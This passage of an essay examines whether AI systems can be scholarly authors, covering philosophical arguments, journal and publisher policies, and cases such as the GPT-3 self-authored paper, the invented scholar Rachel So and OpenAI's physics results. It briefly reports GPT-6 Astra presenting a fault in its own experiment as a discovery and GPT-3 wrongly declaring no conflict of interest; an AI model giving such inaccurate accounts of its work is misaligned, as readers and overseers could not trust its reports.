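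This explains the annoyance, but it means reading the same word differently in two very similar sentences. When a word is used in two senses at once, the sentence usually sounds like a joke, as in "She lost her keys and her temper." But "Her tutor wrote the first essay and ChatGPT the second" sounds ordinary, which suggests that "wrote" means the same thing both times. Conservatives can accept this, since they do not deny that ChatGPT's outputs are writings, only that producing them makes it an author.

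Alice's signature is a harder case for them, because on the conservative account signing a text can make someone its author, as when Elizabeth signs the snail's trail. The teacher would then be wrong to say that Alice was not the author. The best reply is probably the earlier one, that appropriation brings the burdens of authorship without the credit. Alice was assigned to compose an essay, and signing a generated one doesn't complete the assignment, even if she has checked it thoroughly. A journal needs reliable results and someone to answer for them, so a scientist who has thoroughly checked a generated paper may have met that need.

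### Behaviour as evidence of a mind

*The Philosopher, the Bot, the Student, His Essay* (Stairs, 2023) gives the usual interpretation of Turing's conversational test, that a computer is artificially intelligent if nobody can distinguish its output from that of an intelligent human. Applied to Alice's essay, the argument is that people who write this well have beliefs and intentions, so ChatGPT probably has them too. This argument is more ambitious than the one from equal quality, because anyone who makes it accepts the conservatives' view of what an author needs and tries to show that ChatGPT has it.

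In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that shows how the inference can go wrong. Suppose that a test lasts an hour, so that the two sides could type only finitely many conversations. Programmers list every one in which the machine's side is sensible. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass the test, but only by looking things up. Any intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers, who would also have the best claim to authorship of anything it printed.

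Block's machine shows that behaviour alone does not guarantee a mind, because two systems can behave alike and work quite differently. It makes much the same point as the Chinese room, but Block's objection is to one way of producing the answers, not to every program. His machine gives us no reason to think that language models work by looking things up, and simple arithmetic shows that they cannot be doing so in general. Suppose that an examiner asks 20 questions and picks each from 10,000 possibilities. The number of different examinations is

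10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰,

which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer could store an answer for each. A model that copes with whatever the examiner asks must be working its answers out from something far more compact. Experiments have found a few of the intermediate steps, such as the representation of Texas that Claude 3.5 Haiku used on the way from Dallas to Austin.

The arithmetic also shows why a finished essay is weak evidence. A machine needs to store only one essay to produce a good one on a title known in advance, and a student can do the same by memorizing it. This is one reason universities hold oral examinations.

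The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied by imagining an examiner who asks the machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of its sonnet. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. Turing thought that if a machine could keep this up, hardly anyone would say it was merely repeating what it had learned. He was relying on the machine's defence of the sonnet, and the sonnet alone would not have been enough.

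The objection to the Turing-style inference is therefore strong when there is nobody to question about the text, but weaker when the system can answer questions. Each good answer to an unexpected question makes it less likely that the system memorised the text or stitched it together, and more likely that it has some grasp of the subject. Questions can also reveal that it lacks this grasp. GPT-6 Astra, for example, mistook a fault in its own experiment for a discovery about other models. Its report read like a finding, but a single question about the set-up might have exposed the mistake.

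But even good answers may not show that a system wrote the text. A chatbot in a new conversation normally has no record of writing the essay. It could probably defend Alice's essay and a rival's about equally well, just as a good colleague can defend a paper she had no part in. Good answers are evidence that the chatbot understands the essay, not that it authored it. A human author can also explain why she abandoned an earlier version. A research agent with complete logs could do this too, and a reader could check its account against the logs.

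Conservatives can accept that a machine might pass such an examination. In *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, Caterina Moruzzi interprets copyright law's requirement of a human author as a proxy for capacities such as intentional agency and control over how the work develops, not as a rule about species. Long, searching questioning could in principle provide evidence that a machine has those capacities, but it could not show that the machine is responsible for the paper, because passing a test does not impose a duty.

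### Rules that nobody can enforce

The practical argument does not depend on any claim about minds. Resnik and colleagues cite two 2026 articles for it, Puche and Sultan's defence of AI as an "author" in *Head and Neck Pathology* and an article by Floridi. The argument is roughly that scientists now commonly write with AI and nobody can reliably tell the results from human prose, so journals should stop asking about a text's provenance (who or what produced it) and ask only who is responsible for it.

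Resnik and colleagues reply that authorship has always been hard to police. Before generative AI, an editor could not tell whether a clinical investigator, a graduate student or a paid technical writer had drafted a paper, but that did not make ghost or honorary authorship acceptable. They regard authorship requirements as ethical ideals that have probably never been enforceable like laws.

A practice can be wrong even if nobody can detect it. A paper by a hidden ghostwriter still misleads its readers about who did the work. But a rule that nobody can check mainly disadvantages the people who obey it. In the comments on *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Eli Alshanetsky says that without a public way to verify human authorship, journals would have to rely on pledges and on the subjective impressions of editors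 and referees. That would favour people whose word editors already trust and people who know what a particular group of readers takes for human writing. Rules against plagiarism work, he says, because an investigator can trace the source. Ghostwriting also tends to leave evidence, such as contracts, payments and people who may talk, but a scientist who uses a model on her own may leave none beyond her own testimony.

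Referees already face this difficulty. Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises them to collect a few passages that strike them as AI-written, explain why and write to the editor. It advises against running the manuscript through a detector, because doing so may breach confidentiality and the accuracy of detectors seems questionable. The editor may then have to decide on the basis of those few passages.

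The argument also overstates how poor detection is. The best detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-generated, although light editing can still get AI text past them. Schuklenk says in his BMJ commentary that they misclassify the prose of non-native English speakers. Large audits discussed in *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* suggest that this is not true of Pangram, whose false-alarm rate for non-native writers was indistinguishable from its overall rate. Records kept during the work are a better basis for a rule than detection afterwards. *Disclosure is not documentation* recommends that researchers document how they used AI tools, which outputs they kept and how they checked the final manuscript. Such records would not catch a determined liar, but an honest author could show them to an editor who doubted her.

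A simpler reply, which Resnik and colleagues do not make, is that editors can enforce the ban on AI authors by reading the byline, without having to detect AI text. Undetectable text makes it hard to enforce rules about disclosing or limiting the use of AI. But it would be equally hard to enforce a rule requiring AI systems to appear in the byline, since editors would depend on scientists to admit that a system had written the paper. The argument may be a reason to ask fewer questions about how a text was produced, but it does not support the claim that a machine is its author.

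Resnik and colleagues read Floridi's article as favouring an approach under which journals could name AI systems as authors while people remained answerable for the research. But if people answer for everything, readers can only learn from the system's name in the byline how the text was produced, information that this approach was supposed to make unnecessary. A note in the methods section could give it more precisely.

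Floridi's *The editor's signature*, a separate proposal for journals designed around AI, leaves responsibility with people. He estimates that authors spend 15 to 18 hours on formatting and submission for each published paper, and that current AI tools could take over about two-thirds of this work. Checks for conflicts of interest and statements about funding and ethics would still need human judgment, as would certification, which he considers the journal's central task. In certification, accountable editors accept responsibility for what they publish even though the evidence is uncertain.

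Schuklenk also ties authorship to answerability and not to provenance, but he sees no reason to list AI systems in the byline. He says that editors could never verify who wrote a manuscript, with or without AI, and that accountability should come from submitting a paper, not from composing it. Kodsi, whom the blog Inframethodology (2026) discusses, argues more generally that the purpose of writing is to communicate, not to display an unaided mind, so it matters less who first generated a sentence. Writers have always had help from teachers, editors, style guides and stock phrases.

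Journals can reasonably ignore who or what drafted a sentence, though not where a measurement came from. *Provenance, Not Prohibition* (Johnson, 2026) disagrees with this less than it seems to when it calls loss of provenance the central risk of AI in publishing. Johnson wants readers to be able to trace how the claims, citations, analyses and interpretations in a paper were produced and verified, and also advises journals against bans that they cannot verify. A scientist could meet this demand without saying which sentences a model drafted, but a paper she typed entirely by herself would fail it if she could not say where her data came from.

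Keeping answerability as the test helps only if somebody can answer for the text. Tursunbayeva (2026), in *Beyond AI disclosure*, warns that generative AI can produce competent-looking content that nobody can defend, and holds that no gain in efficiency justifies publishing such a claim. The danger is greatest when a text is indistinguishable from an expert's, because nothing in the prose alerts the person who signs it. Levy would add that many human authors cannot defend their whole papers either, so a strict test would exclude some of them too.

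### What the source tells a busy reader

Schuklenk's indifference to who composed a text is reasonable if referees can judge the text well on its own. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that readers usually can. He argues, as Daily Nous reports, that readers have better evidence that a text is worth thinking about if an expert wrote it than if a model generated it. He calls this "evidence about evidence" and holds that it applies even when the two texts are identical.

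Readers need such evidence because they lack the time and knowledge to assess every step themselves. They have to decide which papers to read, which details to take on trust and when to look up an independent source. The same text can therefore deserve different treatment depending on where it came from. Alice's teacher can still think that the argument is good after learning about ChatGPT, but she has a reason to check the quotations.

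Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that 40 percent of papers by experts in some field reward careful reading, but only 5 percent of papers that a model generates on request. A reader skims a paper and gets a good impression. Worthwhile papers make a good impression 90 percent of the time, and the others 30 percent of the time. If an expert wrote the paper, the chance that it is worth reading is

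(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.30) ≈ 0.67.

If a model generated it, the chance is

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 0.14.

The reader had the same impression both times, but she should read the expert's paper and probably skip the other.

Schwitzgebel concludes that journals should reject AI-written philosophy. Dale Miller objects in the comments that publication in *Ethics*, a leading journal, is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that its origin hardly matters. The same invented example can show how far this is true. Suppose that referees accept 80 percent of worthwhile papers and 5 percent of the others, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the reader's.

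| Chance that the paper is worth reading (invented figures) | An expert wrote it | A model generated it |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking at it | 40% | 5% |
| After a good first impression | 67% | 14% |
| After a journal has also accepted it | 97% | 72% |

Acceptance narrows the gap considerably but does not close it. The gap might be wider in practice, because fluent prose could mislead the referees as it misled the reader. Another commenter says that published papers by people also vary greatly in quality, even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than any referee. Miller's objection is therefore good advice for readers of published work, but it helps editors less, because they see papers before anyone has certified them.

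Schwitzgebel has a further reason for distrusting a generated text even when an expert has approved it. People easily accept a roughly right word when they read a finished sentence, but they have to look for the word when they compose one. He also suspects that experts' word choices reflect sensitivities they are unaware of, so they could not notice what is missing when they check a model's version. If so, appropriating a text gives readers weaker evidence than writing it does, although the person who signs is just as answerable. He adds that this is not a reason to reject every use of language models in writing.

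The argument depends on how good models are. Schwitzgebel claims that human experts think differently and better than language models, but this will not hold equally well everywhere or forever. If models' papers were worth reading as often as experts' papers, knowing the source would no longer help readers choose what to read. Once Lean has checked a mathematical proof, readers don't need the author's reputation as evidence that it is correct.

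Readers want more than correctness, however. In the comments on Schwitzgebel's argument, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran recounts a conversation with someone who worked on AI proofs at OpenAI and had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading, partly because many of the correct ones were so badly written. If those figures are typical, a reader who picks such a paper at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding one worth reading. An expert who read all 1,000 and recommended the ten would give other readers most of the guidance that Schwitzgebel values, even though she wrote none of them.

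## AI systems named as authors, and the rules journals adopted

Before journals had rules about AI authors, a few researchers listed a model as an author on their papers. They then had to fill in forms on its behalf, and ran into most of the problems that editors soon gave as reasons for refusing AI authors.

### A first author with no surname

In 2022 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who studies the use of AI in psychiatry at Gothenburg, asked GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, to write a 500-word academic text about itself, with references. The result read like the introduction to a fairly good paper, so she and her adviser, Steinn Steingrimsson, decided to have it write a whole one. As she recounts in Scientific American's *We Asked GPT-3 to Write an Academic Paper about Itself*, they prompted it section by section, used its third attempt at the latest, and did not edit the text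 or pick out the best passages. The model finished in two hours. They kept GPT-3 as the topic because the model had little literature on it to draw on, and because mistakes about it would do little harm.

A peer-reviewed journal's submission form required a surname for the first author, GPT-3, so Osmanovic Thunström entered "None". She gave OpenAI's website as the affiliation, and had to use her own and Steingrimsson's telephone number and e-mail address. To answer the form's question about whether all the authors consented to publication, she asked GPT-3 if it agreed to be first author, and it answered yes. She also asked it about conflicts of interest, and it answered that it had none.

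GPT-3's consent to being an author meant little, because a model picks among likely words and might have refused on another try. Osmanovic Thunström writes that a refusal would have stopped her. GPT-3's answer that it had no conflicts of interest was probably wrong, since the paper was about a commercial product and the first author's affiliation was the company that sells it. *Can GPT-3 write an academic paper on itself, with minimal human input?* concludes in its abstract that the benefits of letting GPT-3 write about itself outweigh the risks. An OpenAI employee who submitted that conclusion would have had to declare an interest. The two human authors could have declared one on the model's behalf, but they asked the model instead.

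Osmanovic Thunström also wondered how anyone could ask a nonhuman author to accept suggestions and revise its text. Stokel-Walker (2023) reports in *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*, a *Nature* news article, that one journal rejected the paper and another accepted it, with GPT-3 as an author, after Osmanovic Thunström had rewritten it to meet the reviewers' requests. GPT-3, the first author, had not answered the reviewers or made the corrections, and the accepted text was no longer entirely GPT-3's output.

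### ChatGPT bylines and their corrections

Stokel-Walker counted at least four authorship credits for AI on papers and preprints by mid-January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release. In the journal *Oncoscience*, ChatGPT was the first author of an article on the drug rapamycin, ahead of Alex Zhavoronkov, head of the drug company Insilico Medicine. A preprint on ChatGPT's performance in the US medical licensing exam listed it among the authors because it had helped write several sections. *Nurse Education in Practice* ran an editorial by Siobhan O'Connor and ChatGPT.

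Two of these bylines soon changed. Roger Watson, the editor of *Nurse Education in Practice*, told *Nature* that he had let the credit through by mistake, because editorials go through a different system from research papers. The journal then issued a correction that left O'Connor as the only author. The study of the licensing examination came out in *PLOS Digital Health* in February 2023 without ChatGPT in the byline. *Critical Care* also published a correction that year to remove ChatGPT from the byline of a paper by Salvagno, Taccone and Gerli on whether AI can help with scientific writing.

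These corrections dealt only with the byline. Editors could already write only to the people who had used ChatGPT, so removing its name did not change who would answer for the text. But the original byline of O'Connor's editorial showed readers that a chatbot had a part in it, and readers of the corrected version have to learn this from a note or from the text.

Richard Sever, a co-founder of medRxiv, which hosted the licensing-examination preprint, told Stokel-Walker that people should distinguish the formal role of author of a scholarly manuscript from the general sense of an author as someone who writes a document. He thought ChatGPT might have been an author of part of the preprint in the general sense, but that only people should be listed because the formal role carries legal responsibility. Journals have since followed this distinction in their rules, usually without stating it.

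### The reasons in the rules

Journals acted within weeks. *Nature* announced in January 2023 that it would not credit a language model as an author, because authors are accountable for their work and an AI tool cannot be. Two days later Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, gave a different main reason in his editorial *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author* (2023). Authors who publish in *Science* certify that their work is original, and Thorp regarded text from ChatGPT as plagiarised from ChatGPT, so he banned both generated text and AI authors. That November *Science* began to allow generated text if authors disclose it, but kept the ban on AI authors. The originality objection applied to any use of generated text, so once the journal allowed such text, accountability was the main reason left for not listing a model as an author.

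The advisory bodies followed. COPE's statement of 13 February (2023) added that AI tools, besides being unable to take responsibility, are not legal entities and so cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. The World Association of Medical Editors had issued recommendations in January and expanded them in May. The later version, *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts* (Zielinski, Winker and colleagues, 2023), adds that in most countries an author must be a legal person. It also states that a chatbot cannot give final approval to a paper or be accountable for it, has no affiliation apart from its developer, and can neither "understand" a conflict-of-interest statement nor sign one.

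ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* rejects AI authorship on grounds of responsibility alone. In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors should not list AI as an author of their own work or cite it as the author of other material.

Learned societies have mostly borrowed these reasons. The American Mathematical Society adopted COPE's statement, according to its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) excludes generative tools from authorship because they are "unable to be accountable for all aspects of the work". The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* took a different approach in October 2026. Its policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026), opens by describing philosophy as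 a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding and not just at producing truths.

| Rule | Reason for excluding AI systems |
|---|---|
| *Nature*, January 2023 | No accountability |
| *Science*, January 2023 | Generated text is not original; authors must be accountable |
| COPE, February 2023 | No responsibility; no legal standing to declare interests or license text |
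| World Association of Medical Editors, May 2023 | No accountability or final approval; no legal standing; no understanding of a conflict-of-interest statement |
| ICMJE | No responsibility for accuracy, integrity and originality |
| London Mathematical Society, November 2025 | No accountability for all aspects of the work |
| BJPS, October 2026 | Authors must take responsibility; philosophy is for persons and aims at understanding |

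Accountability or responsibility appears in every row of the table. Understanding appears in only two, and in neither does it have the meaning it has in the conservatives' argument about knowledge. The medical editors' point is only about understanding the conflict-of-interest form. It is now dated, since a present-day model can explain what a conflict of interest is and would probably point out that a paper about its own maker's product involves one. The philosophers' point is about the purpose of their discipline. Even a model with perfect understanding would not be one of the persons for whom, on their view, people do philosophy.

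None of these bodies bases its rules on the claim that a model does not know or intend what it writes. The rules could stay as they are even if new experiments showed that models plan whole papers and understand every step. They would be undermined if someone showed that authors need not be answerable for their work, so Levy's criticism of COPE matters more to editors than thought experiments about understanding, such as the octopus test and the Chinese room.

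The legal reasons against AI authorship are weaker than the one about responsibility. A dead author cannot declare interests or sign a licence, so her colleagues and her estate do it for her. Osmanovic Thunström could have declared OpenAI's interest in the GPT-3 paper in the same way. A legislature could also give AI systems legal standing without making them any better able to answer a referee. The legal test is easy to apply, though, because an editor can see that nobody has signed the form without needing a theory of responsibility.

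The rules also differ in how permanent they sound. COPE states without qualification that AI tools cannot be authors. Under Springer's *Guidance on Use of LLMs (Large Language Models)*, models "do not currently satisfy" the criteria, because accountability "cannot be effectively applied" to them. BJPS calls its policy precautionary and expects to revise it as AI changes and philosophical opinion becomes more settled. If the obstacle is a lack of accountability, though, better models alone are unlikely to remove it, because somebody would also have to set up a way of holding them to account.

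### Agreement on the byline and on little else

Lund and Naheem (2024), in *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, examined 300 leading journals in spring 2023 and found that more than half already had a policy on AI authorship. Later that year, Ganjavi and colleagues (2024), writing in the BMJ, looked at the 100 largest publishers and 100 highly ranked journals. Only 24 of the publishers had guidance on generative AI, compared with 87 of the journals. Among those with guidance, 96 percent of the publishers and 98 percent of the journals prohibited naming an AI system as an author. A 2026 review, *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning*, found the same prohibition at Frontiers, Wiley, the BMJ and Cambridge University Press.

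Such agreement is unusual in publishing, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because many journals copied their policies from one another or defer to COPE and ICMJE instead of deciding the question independently. The people involved also overlap. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who restated the case against AI authors in 2026, were among the nine editors behind *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* (Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues, 2023), a joint statement of bioethics and humanities journals.

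The newest policies differ widely on how much a model may do. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal now require a statement about AI in every paper they publish, but Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* that there should be no "penalty" for using it. BJPS strongly discourages authors from using AI to generate arguments, proofs or examples, to summarise other people's work or even to make their prose more readable. The more a paper relies on AI in these ways, the more likely the editors are to reject it without review. Authors who use AI must record the tool, the dates and the exact prompts.

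In September 2026, Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, began judging uses of AI by their risk. *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance* lists polishing language and cleaning data as low risk. The publisher requires more human oversight when AI suggests methods or helps interpret results, and it still forbids using AI to generate a paper's conclusions. Routledge (2026), in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*, explains PLOS's policy changes to authors, reviewers and readers. The journal *Ethics* bars AI tools from authoring or co-authoring a submission. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, its editors may ban people who break its policy from submitting or reviewing.

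Springer Nature's rule bars publication of a paper that an AI agent produced from hypothesis to conclusion, even if an accountable scientist is listed as an author. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* might publish the same paper if the scientist had verified it and disclosed the agent's part. The two publishers agree about who may be an author, but whether journals should publish what machines write is a separate question.

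Scientists follow the rule against listing AI as an author but largely ignore the rule that they disclose its use. Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal (2026), in *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, note that researchers have detected AI-generated text in nearly 90 percent of orthopaedic papers, although very few authors disclose it. Some of this is probably copy-editing, which not every publisher asks authors to declare. But ICMJE warns that failing to disclose may count as misconduct. COPE advises journals to retract papers that involve misrepresentation and gives "undisclosed involvement" of AI as an example, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. If journals applied this literally, they would have to retract a large share of the papers they have published in the last few years. COPE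 is now working on a shared disclosure standard with the International Science Council, the Global Young Academy and the publishers' association STM, which announced the project in *Global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research*.

### Rachel So

Because journals and preprint servers would not accept an AI author, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) worked outside those venues. *Project Rachel* describes how they invented a scholar called Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar", to see whether databases and other academics would treat an AI system like a human researcher.

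Rachel So's papers are all about AI in academic life, including journals' policies, ghost authorship and pen names. The team avoided medicine and the natural sciences, where errors could hurt people. At first a script sent each topic to ScholarQA, a system that summarises scholarly literature, and turned the answer into a formatted paper. Later an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 produced the papers, with access to a database of publications. The team put the papers on an ordinary web server, and Google Scholar indexes documents on such servers if they look like academic papers. The first came out on March 11, 2025. Monperrus and colleagues give the total as 13 in the text but list 16 titles in a table.

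On August 16, 2025, *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a manuscript. The team declined and chose not to tell the editor that So did not exist. Ten days later, a bachelor's thesis at Luleå University of Technology cited one of So's papers, and in November the search engine Perplexity ranked another as its top source on journal policies for AI-generated content.

These results are limited. The invitation to review is the strongest evidence, because an editor is supposed to check a reviewer's record before sending one, but it may show only that nobody looked closely. A citation in a student's thesis is a poor measure of what scholars think. The project did establish that a made-up researcher can get into the databases, though that finding is more about databases than authorship.

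Every paper included a statement that Rachel So "is an AI scientist", so the team did not hide what had written them. The statement also lists research interests, as a person's biography would, but gives no human name, so a reader who found an error would not have learned whom to contact. Under the journals' rules, readers usually know whom to contact but often don't know that a machine did some of the writing.

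The paper about the project follows the journals' convention. Claude 4.5 drafted parts of it and is named in the acknowledgments, while the byline lists three people who take full responsibility for the paper, including the discrepancy between 13 and 16, which a reader can raise with any of them. Monperrus and colleagues want the academic community to accept AI authorship and give AI systems their own author identifiers, though they grant that such systems cannot bear the consequences of misconduct.

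### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference that James Zou and colleagues at Stanford held in October 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring an AI system as first author. People could join in a supporting role. AI systems did the initial reviewing, and human experts then judged the most promising papers. The conference accepted 48 of several hundred submissions.

Because every paper had to list an AI system as its first author, readers learned nothing from seeing one there. The organisers instead had each team fill in a checklist rating who had done the work on the hypothesis, the design, the analysis and the writing, each on a scale from almost entirely human to almost entirely AI. This is similar to the contributor roles that Habgood-Coote proposes, and it would work equally well at a journal that allowed only human authors.

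First place in a byline is usually the most valuable for a career. People lost little by giving it to AI systems at Agents4Science, because hiring committees give little weight to papers from an experimental conference. The conference was a good way to see what AI systems could do, but deciding who gets credit is hard only when a result is valuable.

### Companies that sign for their models

In February 2026 four theoretical physicists and Kevin Weil of OpenAI released *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists use amplitudes to calculate how likely a given collision is. They had generally taken one class of gluon amplitudes to be zero. The human authors worked out cases with up to six gluons by hand and got very long expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these and guessed a formula for any number of gluons,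 and an internal OpenAI model then found a proof in about 12 hours. People checked the formula against established methods.

The model is not in the byline, but Weil signed "on behalf of OpenAI". The phrase is common. Zielinski and colleagues signed their recommendations on behalf of the board of the World Association of Medical Editors, and Routledge signed the PLOS Medicine editorial on behalf of the journal's staff editors. Those groups consist of people who could have signed for themselves, whereas OpenAI's main contribution to the physics paper was a model's output. By signing, Weil took ownership of that contribution and could reply to letters about it. The physicists could do much more, since a colleague who doubted the formula could ask any of them to defend it.

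No such experts vouched for the mathematical results that followed. Readers of OpenAI's August proofs had only the company's promise that they were correct, and its withdrawal of three manuscripts in October tested that promise. OpenAI corrected the record faster than most people do, so a company can evidently do part of what journals ask of an author. But three withdrawals in a day are poor evidence of how many errors remain, because hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the manuscripts by then.

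COPE's reasons for excluding AI tools do not apply to a company. OpenAI is a legal entity that can license a text and declare a conflict of interest, which is substantial when a paper advertises the company's product. ICMJE's criteria are harder for it to meet, because an author must also have contributed to the work and drafted or revised the paper. If a company does this by running its model, so does a hospital researcher who subscribes to one, and the criteria exclude almost nobody. It is simpler to call the company the guarantor of the papers and leave open whether they have an author.

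The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (fourth version, October 2026) give some official support to the idea that an institution can answer for research. They place accountability with both researchers and their institutions, but they are not binding, and they assume that a researcher shares the responsibility. They do not cover the case in which an institution answers for an argument that none of its members devised. Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which followed a month later, are closer to that case.

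### Why copyright does not settle the matter

A US court has ruled that a machine cannot be an author, but only under copyright law. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The judges found that the Copyright Act requires a human author because its provisions assume an author who can own property, has a lifespan and heirs, and can sign documents and form intentions. They did not decide whether the US Constitution requires the same, and they did not rule out copyright in works that people make with the help of AI. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

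The ruling decides who can own a text, which is a separate question from who counts as its scientific author. Copyright protects a paper's wording but not its findings, so a statistician who wrote none of the sentences can be an author without having created anything copyrightable. Papers by scientists who work for the US government have no copyright in the United States, but the scientists are still considered their authors. When employees write something as part of their job, American law usually treats the employer as the author, while a journal would list the employees. Even if Congress let machines hold copyright, a journal would still need a person to contact about the data.

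### Identifiers for AI systems

In July 2026 two of Rachel So's inventors proposed a remedy for the confusion their project had exposed. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) describes an "AI Contributor Identifier" modelled on ORCID, the number that databases use to tell researchers apart. Each AI system would have a public record of its model and version, creation date and operator. Anyone registering a system would need their own ORCID, which would give readers who found fabricated data a link to a responsible person, something Rachel So's papers lacked. Publishers could include the identifier in an article's metadata, and journals that ban AI authors could use it to reject their manuscripts. Vidal and Monperrus have a working prototype and would like a nonprofit to take over the registry.

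Vidal and Monperrus deliberately leave open whether an AI system may be an author. Their scheme resembles the identifier that Resnik and colleagues compare to a microscope's serial number, which was meant to let others check whether papers from the same system share an error. It is less suited to that use because the operator decides whether a new model gets a new identifier or keeps the old one. If one identifier covers three different models, the record of its past papers is a poor guide to the next one. Vidal and Monperrus add that the operator might also ask the agent to decide, though its answer would probably not be informative.

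The scheme also depends more on honesty than they suggest. They expect it to make disclosure enforceable without relying on authors' voluntary compliance, but somebody still has to register the system and enter the number. A scientist who wants to hide an agent's work will leave the field blank. The link to a person is only as reliable as ORCID's checks, which can consist of just confirming an e-mail address. Monperrus and colleagues had already called for stronger checks to keep out fake human profiles.

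Diomidis Spinellis, a computer scientist, found an AI-generated article published under his name without his knowledge. An identifier for machines would not have helped him, because the byline listed a real researcher and any field for AI contributors would have been left blank. The journal could have caught the fraud by asking Spinellis whether the paper was his, using an address that he, not the submitter, had supplied.
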